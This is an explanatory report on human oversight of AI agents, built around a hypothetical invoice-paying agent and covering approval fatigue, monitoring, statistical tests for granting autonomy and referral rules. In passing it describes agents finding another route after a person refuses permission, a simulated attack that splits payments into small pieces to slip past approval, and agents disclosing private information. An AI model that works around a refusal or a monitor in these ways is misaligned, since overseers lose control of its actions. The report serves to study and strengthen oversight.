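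The reply matters for oversight. If the agent pays the wrong account, the supplier has reason to be disappointed with the agent. But she has reason to feel betrayed by the company if it told her that a clerk was checking payments and gave the clerk no way to stop them. Trust therefore remains relevant to AI despite the philosophical objection, which directs attention to the people who make promises about AI.

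### What adding a person does to trust

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) report an experiment from December 2019 that asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between imaginary systems for handling permits. Each participant saw five pairs of systems for work visas and five for parking permits. The systems varied at random in several features, including accuracy, cost and the share of the decision that an official made. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the probability that people would choose a system.

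| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking permits, little official discretion | Parking permits, much official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 points | +3 points | +1 point |
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 points | +15 points | +11 points |
| No right of appeal | −9 points | −11 points | −12 points |
| No information available about the algorithm | −3 points | −5 points | −3 points |

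Human involvement made a small difference. The 3-point effect is only weakly significant (p < 0.1), and the 1-point effect is indistinguishable from zero. A right of appeal mattered more in all three cases. More human involvement also did little to make people accept an inaccurate system. But the experiment varied how much of each decision an official made, so it did not test oversight in which a person watches a system and intervenes.

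Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics found a clearer preference for people. They asked 2,100 people in Hungary about imaginary decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and investment, randomly assigning each person to read about decisions with human involvement or decisions supported by AI. According to RECENS's *New publication by Ferenc Orbán and Ádám Stefkovics* (2025), participants trusted the human decisions more in every domain except investment. Average trust was about 5.1 points on the study's scale with human involvement and about half a point lower with AI. The gap was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities.

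That experiment compares human decisions with AI decisions, so it doesn't show what happens when an organisation adds an overseer to an AI system. It does offer some support for the idea of institutional trust, because participants who had more confidence in institutions such as parliament, the courts and the police also tended to trust the AI decisions more. This link was about as strong as it was for human decisions.

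Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova came closer to testing oversight itself, in an experiment they describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers told the students that both sources performed equally well on average, and picked human estimates almost identical to the model's.

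When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall, although the loss after algorithmic advice was small enough to be due to chance. An overseer is most useful when the system is badly wrong, yet participants were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less.

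The students had no information that the model lacked, so an experienced clerk with access to suppliers' records might do better than they did. They were also supervising a tool they used themselves. The extra 7 points might reflect a wish for control rather than greater trust in the algorithm. Irlenbusch describes work by Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) in which people relied too little on both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were, apparently because they disliked giving up the decision.

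Newer experiments also separate the appeal of human involvement from its effect on results. Irlenbusch reports that Greiner and colleagues (2026) made people on fixed pay more willing to use an algorithm by describing it as "human-augmented". In a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana, Awuah and colleagues (2026) found that full automation outperformed evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and returned to their own ways of grading. But Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people improved loan decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case. People generally seem to like human involvement, but it improves decisions only when the person knows something the system doesn't and uses that knowledge well.

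### More trust without less risk

Oversight makes things worse in one respect if people trust a system more because it has an overseer, but the overseer stops no errors. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use a tool called DocBot to plan treatments. One fully automates the plans, while doctors at the other review them and can change them. Most of us would probably prefer the second hospital.

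The article suggests that patients may have that preference because they expect a doctor to prevent mistakes, notice their circumstances, explain the plan, listen to objections and answer for the result. Any of these expectations could be wrong. A doctor who cannot explain DocBot's diagnosis does not make the process more transparent, and one who has no authority to change the plan cannot act on the patient's objections. Even a person whose role is purely symbolic may make an automated process feel more familiar.

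People usually use a system more when they trust it more. Suppose 660 of every 1,000 companies would buy a payments agent without an overseer and 730 would buy it with one. If the overseers catch nothing, the error rate stays the same, but the agents make about 11% more errors in total because more companies use them.

A defender of the overseers could reply that the extra use may still be beneficial. If clerks working without the agent would pay 3% of invoices wrongly and the agent only 1%, each company that uses the agent makes fewer mistakes, even if it adopted it for a mistaken reason. This is a serious reply, because distrust can also do harm. But it justifies only using the agent, not claiming that somebody is catching its errors, and the company could justify that use by publishing the two error rates. Once suppliers discover that nobody is catching the errors, they may also stop believing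 the company's accurate claims.

Horvath and colleagues' results suggest that better information could help. Their participants saw each system's accuracy in a table, and the difference between 80% and 99% accuracy affected their choices at least four times as much as having an official make most of the decision. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely have such complete information in real life. If a company published how many planted errors its clerk catches, suppliers could base their trust on that figure. But no experiment described here has tested whether people would trust an overseer less after learning that she catches few errors, so many might ignore it.

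### Designing for overseers who may fail

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposes a different response in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that organisations should design oversight assuming that overseers, too, may lack competence or have bad incentives. He takes the idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office, divide power and let courts review decisions in case officials behave badly. Citizens can then trust the institutions without trusting every person in them.

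Laux adapts this thinking into six principles for overseeing AI, including requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having more than one person decide. At the payments company, a clerk might supervise the agent for three months and then return to other work. She would record why she released a doubtful payment, and a second clerk would check changed bank details without seeing the first clerk's verdict.

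The benefit of a second clerk depends on whether the two miss different errors. If each independently catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91%, and the bad payments that get through fall from 6 a day to about 2. If both miss the same 6 because those invoices look perfect, the second clerk adds nothing. A bank statement or a call to the supplier might then help more than a second clerk, because it provides new evidence.

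Laux also wants evidence that overseers can do what organisations tell them. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, he imagined an employer who gives an overseer two sheets of paper about errors and bias, then ticks a box to say she has her instructions. He would prefer to test whether overseers follow instructions as intended before relying on them, but accepts that this is slow and expensive.

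He makes an argument about design and doesn't measure how many errors his principles would prevent. Adding overseers can also blur responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found with their hiring system. Even so, his approach fits the experimental evidence better than a policy that assumes the overseer will succeed. It also gives the company something sensible to tell suppliers, namely what happens when the clerk misses an error.

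### Should agents earn autonomy in stages?

Trust in an agent could also grow with its record. Cheng and colleagues, who hold that trustworthiness comes from transparency and accountability, propose four stages. An agent first advises human decision-makers, then shares decisions with them. In the third stage it works alone within limits, subject to human review. In the fourth it works independently, while people set policy and can audit what it does. The agent should advance to the next stage only when there is evidence that it is safe, predictable and aligned with what people want.

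Cheng and colleagues base the stages on an analogy with cars. With early driver assistance, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Later systems took over parking and changing lanes on motorways while the driver watched. They argue that this gradual progress helped win the public over, and also let engineers find unusual cases and drivers learn the systems' limits.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, experimented with a car that drove itself on motorways while an employee stayed ready to take over. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had filmed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Waymo abandoned the feature and concentrated on cars that would not need a passenger to take over. It still gathered evidence gradually, testing its cars for years with trained safety drivers, but it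 gave up the idea that ordinary users could reliably oversee cars that were not yet fully autonomous.

That failure is a problem for Cheng and colleagues, who consider human oversight especially important in the intermediate stages. An agent in those stages usually works correctly, so the clerk's attention is likely to drift, and each error she misses makes the agent look more ready for promotion.

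Payment errors can also be harder to notice than car crashes, since a payment to the wrong account may go undetected until a supplier complains. Cheng and colleagues expect agents to mature faster than cars because digital systems give faster feedback. This is plausible for errors that lead to a complaint or a rejected payment, but errors that nobody notices produce no feedback.

None of this refutes the proposal that autonomy should depend on evidence. But in describing the stages, Cheng and colleagues don't specify how much improvement is enough, or how many tasks an agent must complete to demonstrate it.

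### How many clean tasks are enough?

Suppose the developer fixes the payments agent's worst faults. The company is willing to stop checking individual payments if the agent makes a serious error, meaning it sends money to the wrong account, on fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000. At 2,000 invoices a day, this limit would still allow one such error every five working days.

If the agent makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and its errors are independent of each other, the probability that it completes *n* tasks without a serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company's 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance. For large *n*, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

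After 300 clean tasks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. The company needs about 30,000 clean tasks to lower it to 1 in 10,000. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a record, which is different from a 95% probability that the agent is good enough.

The same calculation applies to cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than American drivers did. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

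For the payments agent, 30,000 tasks are enough only if reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch a share *d* of the errors, they find errors at a rate of *d* × *p*, where *p* is the true error rate. After *n* tasks in which reviewers find nothing wrong, the upper limit on *p* is then 3/(*n* × *d*), so the company needs 30,000/*d* such tasks.

| Serious errors that reviewers catch | Tasks with no error found | Working days at 2,000 invoices a day |
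|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 15 |
| 70% | about 43,000 | about 21 |
| 40% | 75,000 | about 38 |
| 25% | 120,000 | 60 |

A company that handles 2,000 invoices a day can reach these numbers. An office whose agent books 20 trips a day would need 1,500 working days, or about six years, to complete 30,000 tasks. Ordinary use may never produce enough evidence about agents that do rare but important work.

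Imperfect checking can still be efficient. 43,000 quick checks of 14.4 seconds each take about 170 hours, whereas 30,000 thorough checks of five minutes each take 2,500 hours. But the quick checks are enough only if the clerk catches 70% of serious errors at that speed. If the clerk catches 70% of the errors planted over four weeks, the true rate could still be as low as 61%, which would raise the number of tasks needed to about 49,000. Serious errors may also be harder to spot than the planted ones. If the clerk cannot detect them at all, no number of tasks that pass the check will show that they are rare.

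A good agent can fail the test by bad luck. An agent that makes a serious error on 1 invoice in 100,000 has a tenth of the error rate the company allows, but it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 30,000 tasks. If the company finds exactly one, it can extend the test to about 47,000 fully checked tasks instead of starting again. The upper limit for one error is about 4.7/*n*, so a single error in that many tasks would support the same conclusion. But the company should choose its rule in advance, because if it keeps extending the test until the agent passes, it will sometimes approve an agent that is too unreliable.

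### What a clean record cannot carry over

According to Jacovi and colleagues, people who trust a system because of its past performance assume that the data represent the cases in which they will rely on it, that conditions will not change much over time, and that the measure of success captures what they are trusting the system to do. Each of these assumptions can fail for an agent.

If the developer updates the underlying model, the old record describes a system that the company no longer uses. On a strict view, the company must start counting again. A month of 21 working days produces 42,000 invoices, so a company that needs 43,000 and receives an update every month would never finish. It might reasonably count some of the old evidence if the update was small. If it treated each old task as worth a tenth of a new one, 30,000 fully checked tasks would count as 3,000, and the upper limit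 would rise to 1 in 1,000. But the company cannot use the 3/*n* formula to work out whether a tenth is the right discount.

A new kind of task causes a similar problem even when the model stays the same. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 clean invoices involved changed bank details. For those invoices, the upper limit is 1%, 100 times higher than the limit for the whole set. If the company took over another business in which half of the 2,000 daily invoices had changed bank details, its record would not rule out about 10 serious errors a day from those invoices.

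Errors may also come in groups. Suppose the 30,000 invoices came from 600 suppliers, with 50 invoices each, and the agent gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong. The company has then seen only 600 independent cases, so the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5% of suppliers. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same supplier's invoices raises the limit. A standard adjustment is to divide 30,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 5,100 independent tasks and an upper limit of about 1 in 1,700.

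Fraud is worse, because it breaks the assumption that future errors will resemble past ones. A criminal who discovers an invoice that deceives the agent can send similar invoices to every company that uses it. A company could process honest invoices for months and learn little about that risk.

The company can get some of the missing evidence from test invoices. At the old rate of 1 invoice in 100, it would take 150 working days to see 3,000 with changed bank details, but the developer could create 3,000 such invoices much sooner. If the agent handled them all correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for that kind of test would be 1 in 1,000. Jacovi and colleagues caution that test cases are imperfect substitutes for real ones, so the company would still need to check some real payments.

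It would also make sense to grant the agent autonomy for particular kinds of payment rather than for all payments. The company could let it pay small invoices from regular suppliers without review while a clerk still checks every change of bank details. If the developer replaces the model, that permission should lapse until the company has tested the new one.

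## How can people supervise an agent while it acts?

A company that lets its agent pay small invoices without review still has to decide what its clerk does while the agent works. If the system only recommended payments, the clerk would approve each one before it was made, but an agent takes many small actions in a row, many of which take effect before anyone has looked at them.

### From one recommendation to a stream of actions

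The payments agent handles 250 invoices an hour and takes four steps on each. A clerk who tried to follow every step would see a new one every 3.6 seconds. If the agent began to misread a new invoice layout and she noticed half an hour later, it would already have processed 125 invoices.

Most of these steps do no lasting harm if they go wrong, because the agent can read an invoice again or search for another order. But if the payment is wrong, the company may never get the money back. In a log, the payment may look much like the three steps before it.

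Some harm emerges only over many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine that the research leader's agent also turns down meetings for her. It has a good reason each time, such as a slot already taken or a minor topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader takes mentoring seriously and would object to this pattern, but she couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

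The payments agent could use up a budget in a similar way. Suppose the company allows €10,000 a month for office supplies, and the agent pays 40 invoices of €25 each working day. Staff ordered the goods, everything arrived and the amounts are right, but the money runs out after ten working days.

### Approving every action

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent stops before each action and asks the clerk whether to go ahead. She sees one proposed payment at a time and can refuse it before the agent sends any money.

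If a clerk takes two minutes to check each payment, checking 2,000 payments a day takes about 67 hours. The company bought the agent to save clerks' time, but it would need more than eight clerks to check the agent's payments. If the agent asks for approval of only the riskiest 5%, one clerk can check those 100 payments in about 3.3 hours.

The number of errors she catches then depends on how well the company picks the 100 payments. Suppose they include 12 of the day's 20 errors, and she catches 70% of errors and wrongly challenges 5% of correct payments. She stops about 8 bad payments and wrongly challenges about 4 correct ones. Roughly two thirds of her challenges are right, compared with 12% if she checked all 2,000 payments at the same rates. But about 12 bad payments still go out, including 8 that nobody checked.

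The €25 invoices would never reach her, and reviewing them wouldn't help because nothing is wrong with any single one. Only a limit on the total can protect the budget. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated attacks in which an agent split a payment into small pieces. Without a limit on the total, the attack succeeded every time under every approval design tested, but it never succeeded when there was a limit.

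People can also approve a harmful action when they have only one to consider. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people in the United States to draft a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then compare it with an agent's version. The researchers had chosen agent messages that gave away sensitive information, but did not mention privacy until after the comparison. Almost half (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% with people's own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. Most participants judged the messages on things like tone and wording. The agents ran on models that are now old, and newer ones may disclose less, but the experiment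 suggests that people easily miss problems they haven't been asked to look for.

The wording of the request therefore matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the request describe the action in plain language, give the agent's reason and let the person approve, reject or change the action. If nobody answers, the agent should wait. For the Northgate payment, the request would need to show the clerk that the order named Northgate Print but the account belonged to Northgate Paint. She could not spot the mismatch from a request that read only "Pay approved invoice, €4,800?"

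Even a refusal may not stop an agent from doing what the person wanted to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a person refuses permission. This is often useful, but if the clerk refuses a bank transfer because she doubts the invoice, she doesn't want the agent to pay by card instead.

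### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop checking them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user often has to judge each step the agent proposes while getting her own work done. Every request for approval delays that work.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't prove they are careless. A clerk who judged every invoice perfectly would approve 99% of the payments agent's requests, because 99% of them are right. To test whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a bad request and see whether they approve it.

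Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

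The testers' own code was not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue would not explain the whole decline. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, which it published to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check called auto mode. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous.

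Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). Testers had refused 6 of the 116 it allowed, so if equally inattentive people had also reviewed those 116, the share blocked would have risen only to 89.6%.

User review can also fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so even an alert user may have no basis for refusing.

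Claude Code's users object when they have something to disagree with. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in them, because users may reject a plan when they just prefer another approach.

Many users turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that setting or chosen "don't ask again" for commands to the operating system. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than users' preferences. Users may switch approval off for the same reasons, so these figures are weak evidence that they think the agent is safe.

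People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble. But people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can object when the agent asks. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. The figures don't show what share of the agent's errors either group noticed.

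### Watching the agent and stepping in

If the clerk watches the agent instead of approving its actions, the agent doesn't wait for her. She sees a running record of what it does and can intervene while an action can still be undone. She has seconds if the bank sends each payment immediately, but most of the day if the company holds payments and releases them together at five o'clock.

Watching also lets her see some patterns she would miss by judging one payment at a time. If her screen shows a running total for each budget, she might notice on the sixth day that 60% of the office supplies budget is gone. But a pattern becomes clear only after part of the harm has happened, and she can't get back what the company has already spent.

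This arrangement is weak because nothing happens unless she notices a problem, and people's attention drifts when a system usually works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. An agent's turns can also be too short or too long to follow easily. In Anthropic's usage data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to follow what it is doing. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025, and few people can concentrate on a log for that long.

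### How software developers supervise agents

Even people who know agents well seem to spend little time watching them work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All the developers used coding agents at least weekly for professional work, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The researchers asked them what they did before, during and after an agent's work, then grouped the answers by theme.

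Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and listed things it must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code himself to show the agent what he wanted. After the agent finished, developers reviewed the results, the form of oversight they discussed most.

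Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers suggest this was because small tasks finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble, it was often from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through could fail. One developer found that giving it new information didn't get it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

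When preparing work for an agent, developers didn't always know how much detail it needed, and it sometimes didn't follow their instructions anyway. Reviewing code was harder when they hadn't written it themselves. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again, because the fix might have changed other parts.

To cope, they used four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
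- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

These shortcuts fail in predictable ways. Agents depart from their plans. Faulty code can pass a test, and most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did not notice that it had. People who trust an agent in an unfamiliar area rely on it most where they are least able to check its work. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can make the same mistake.

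The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair given the volume of code, but the study didn't measure how many errors the developers missed. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

The study had only 17 participants, 12 of whom worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents can also work for longer now than in 2025, so the developers' reason for not watching may no longer apply. It is unclear whether developers now watch more or leave the agent alone for longer.

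### Setting the terms in advance

The developers put most of their effort into the work before and after the agent acts, and Baum and colleagues think that is where it should go. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into five tasks: planning the work, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes less practical as the machine does more by itself, so supervisors have to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

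Managers already delegate to employees in this way, but employees need less explanation. A new clerk learns from her colleagues which suppliers the company values, and her manager can ask whether she understands why. An agent hasn't had this experience, and an explanation in conversation may not change how it behaves later. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to write down four kinds of terms. The payments agent's might look like this:

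| Terms | What they settle | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and what comes first when aims conflict | Pay genuine invoices correctly and on time, and pay small suppliers first when cash is short |
| Authorisation limits | What it may and may not do | Pay only into accounts on the verified list, and spend no more than €10,000 a month on office supplies |
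| Considerations | What it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case | A late payment does more harm to a small supplier than to a large one |
| Triggers for referral | When it must pass a matter to a person | Any change of bank details, or any budget that is 80% spent |

Suppose the triggers produce 60 referrals a day and she spends two minutes on each, or two hours in total. If she has the same 3.3 hours she needed for the riskiest 5%, she can spend the other 80 minutes looking for patterns in payments that nobody reviewed.

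Inspection may show her that the terms are causing trouble. Suppose she adds a trigger for unfamiliar invoice layouts. After a month she finds that the company is paying small suppliers late, because many of them write their own invoices, which the agent keeps referring to her. Every referral followed the terms, but together they caused the company to break its promise to pay small suppliers first. She could revise the terms so that small suppliers' invoices go to the top of her queue.

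Baum and colleagues expect this process to run at several speeds. The clerk might deal with referrals during the day, look for patterns every Friday, and rewrite the terms more thoroughly when the company takes over another business.

| | Approval of each action | Monitoring with power to intervene | Anticipatory oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clerk sees | One proposed payment at a time | A running record of payments | Her own terms, the cases referred to her and later patterns |
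| When she can intervene | Before each payment | Until the payment is final | Before work starts, on referral and after inspection |
| How it fails | Too many requests, fatigue, unclear requests, harm that adds up | Speed, wandering attention, patterns that emerge too late | Cases the terms miss, an agent that ignores them, inspections nobody carries out |
| Her time per day | 67 hours | 8 hours | 3.3 hours, on the assumptions above |

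### Cases that nobody foresaw

One objection is that nobody can write terms for every situation. The company might not think to add a trigger for similar supplier names until it had paid the wrong Northgate. Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), similarly found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

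Baum and colleagues reply that the terms don't have to be complete. They should give reasons that allow for exceptions, and the person should revise them as new cases arise. For example, the research leader's agent might normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not one from a journalist who turns out to be an old collaborator. She couldn't list every such exception in advance, and she doesn't have to if the agent can apply the reason behind the rule.

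This reply works best for small mistakes that are likely to recur, because inspection can catch them before they do much damage. It works less well for a single disastrous payment, since the company would revise its terms only after losing the money. It also relies on the agent recognising what matters in a case. Baum and colleagues cite evidence from Kilov and colleagues that language models do well on neatly written ethical problems but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details from a lot of other information.

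Software can block every payment to an account that isn't on the verified list, whatever the agent decides, but a block like this can't make the agent considerate towards small suppliers. The company should rely on the agent's judgement only for terms where it can tolerate some mistakes.

Another objection is that written terms can create an illusion of control. A company may have a good document, regular inspections and a file of revisions but no influence over what its agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach could become "oversight theatre", and argue only that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. For instance, the company could lower the limit on office supplies in a test and see whether the agent stops sooner. If it doesn't, the limit has no effect. A year of inspections that never led to a revision would also be suspicious.

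The approach of Baum and colleagues has three technical conditions. The system must be able to represent reasons and exceptions instead of reducing them to a fixed list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the terms in the time they have. Revisions must reach the agent promptly and reliably. If a high-risk agent cannot meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues say the organisation should defer its use rather than lower the standard.

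This answer is consistent and prevents a company from using weak oversight as an excuse to go ahead. But an agent can meet the conditions to different degrees, and Baum and colleagues don't say how fully it must meet them. The company that decides whether the agent meets them may also profit from using it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave it to later research to test whether anticipatory oversight reduces errors in practice.

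### Which actions should go to a person?

Under selective approval or anticipatory oversight, someone must decide which actions the agent has to refer to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common method, in which software blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage an action could do and whether it is reversible. The software stops harmless actions if the categories are too broad, but categories that are too detailed take a lot of work to keep up to date.

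*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents can, by default, read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need confirmation to submit a computing job or change the user's files outside the project. Changes outside the project could alter the agent's permissions and so weaken every later check.

Another way to reduce requests for approval is to let the agent act freely inside a closed environment, or sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, but warns that a sandbox protects users only if someone has set its boundaries correctly. As of May 2026, the paper found no commercial product that decided when to ask by assessing each action's risk. Anthropic's auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users since August,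 does something similar by blocking actions it classes as risky. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company could decide which payments to refer to a person based on how much is at stake, whether the payment can be reversed, how uncertain the agent is, or how new the type of payment is. The €4,800 payment to the wrong Northgate shows how each of these criteria could fail.

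A rule based on stakes is easy to apply, but a €5,000 threshold would have let the payment through. A rule based on reversibility would separate reading an invoice from paying it, but most payments are about equally hard to reverse, so the clerk would have to review nearly all 2,000 of them. A rule based on uncertainty depends on the agent knowing when it might be wrong, and the agent reported no doubt about Northgate. A rule based on novelty would flag new suppliers and changed bank details, but both Northgates were already on the company's supplier list. A more useful check would compare the supplier on the order with the owner of the account, since a mismatch is a warning sign even when the agent is confident.

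A company can combine most of these considerations in a simple calculation. Checking a payment is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *d* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the payment is wrong, *L* is the amount at stake, *r* is the share the company would expect to recover, *d* is the probability that the clerk catches the error and *c* is the cost of the check. Two minutes of her time at €30 an hour costs €1. If 1% of payments are wrong, she catches 70% of errors and the company recovers nothing, a check is worthwhile above about €143. If the company would recover half the money, the threshold doubles to about €286. If changed bank details raise the probability of an error to 10%, it falls to about €14.

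Novelty matters because the company doesn't know *p* for a kind of invoice it has never seen. The calculation also ignores the cost of delaying good payments. It treats each payment separately, so the company still needs a limit on the total.

The value of *d* also depends on how many payments the clerk has to check. If too many requests reduce it from 70% to 20%, the threshold for a worthwhile check rises from €143 to €500. Every unnecessary request therefore makes the necessary ones less useful. *Approve What, Exactly?* uses a simulation in which each request makes the next approval more likely, and similarly concludes that reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones are important.

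## What records and controls must an agent provide?

A clerk who reviews a doubtful payment needs to know where the account number came from and needs a way to stop the payment. The developer has to build such records and controls into the agent and the software around it, because the company can't supply them by telling her to pay attention. Some also depend on the bank.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three kinds of measure. An identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which agent. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene. An activity log records the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. All three provide information, but an overseer also needs controls, and the people described in the records need some protection.

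| Requirement | Goal it mainly serves | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier that links each action to an agent and a company | Accountability | The developer issues it, the company attaches it and the bank checks it |
| A log of the agent's steps | Transparency | The developer builds it and the company keeps it |
| A record of what people saw and decided | Accountability | The company |
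| Confirmation of results from outside the agent | Calibrated trust | The company, using the bank's statements |
| Monitoring for broken rules | Trustworthiness | The company and the bank |
| Ways to pause, stop, reverse and hand over | Trustworthiness | The developer builds them, the company gives someone authority to use them and the bank cancels payments |
| Narrow permissions and spending limits | Trustworthiness | The company sets them and software enforces them |
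| Limits on who can read the records | None of the three, but they protect the people in the records | Everyone who keeps records |

Most of these requirements can only be met by several parties together, and each has only part of the information needed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it and the deployer. For example, the company may not know that the model its payments agent uses has changed, and the model's provider doesn't know that two of the company's suppliers share the name Northgate.

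### Whose agent is this?

When Northgate Paint finds an unexpected €4,800 in its account, it may not know that an AI agent sent the money or whom to contact. An identifier on the payment could provide both pieces of information. According to Chan and colleagues, designers have to decide which outputs carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. An identifier for a particular agent is more useful in an investigation.

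The identifier can also lead to an "agent card", which might list test results for the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that hears of an agent running financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

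Companies have since built parts of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a Google Cloud service that gives each agent its own identity and ties it to a trusted computing environment, so that agents can't reuse stolen credentials. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two payment protocols. Google's protocol uses a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction as the user's authorisation, and the system returns a receipt. Visa's protocol lets merchants check an agent's identity.

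A signed mandate for Northgate Print's account could not authorise a payment to Northgate Paint. But if the agent fills in the wrong account before anyone signs, the signature proves only that someone authorised the wrong payment.

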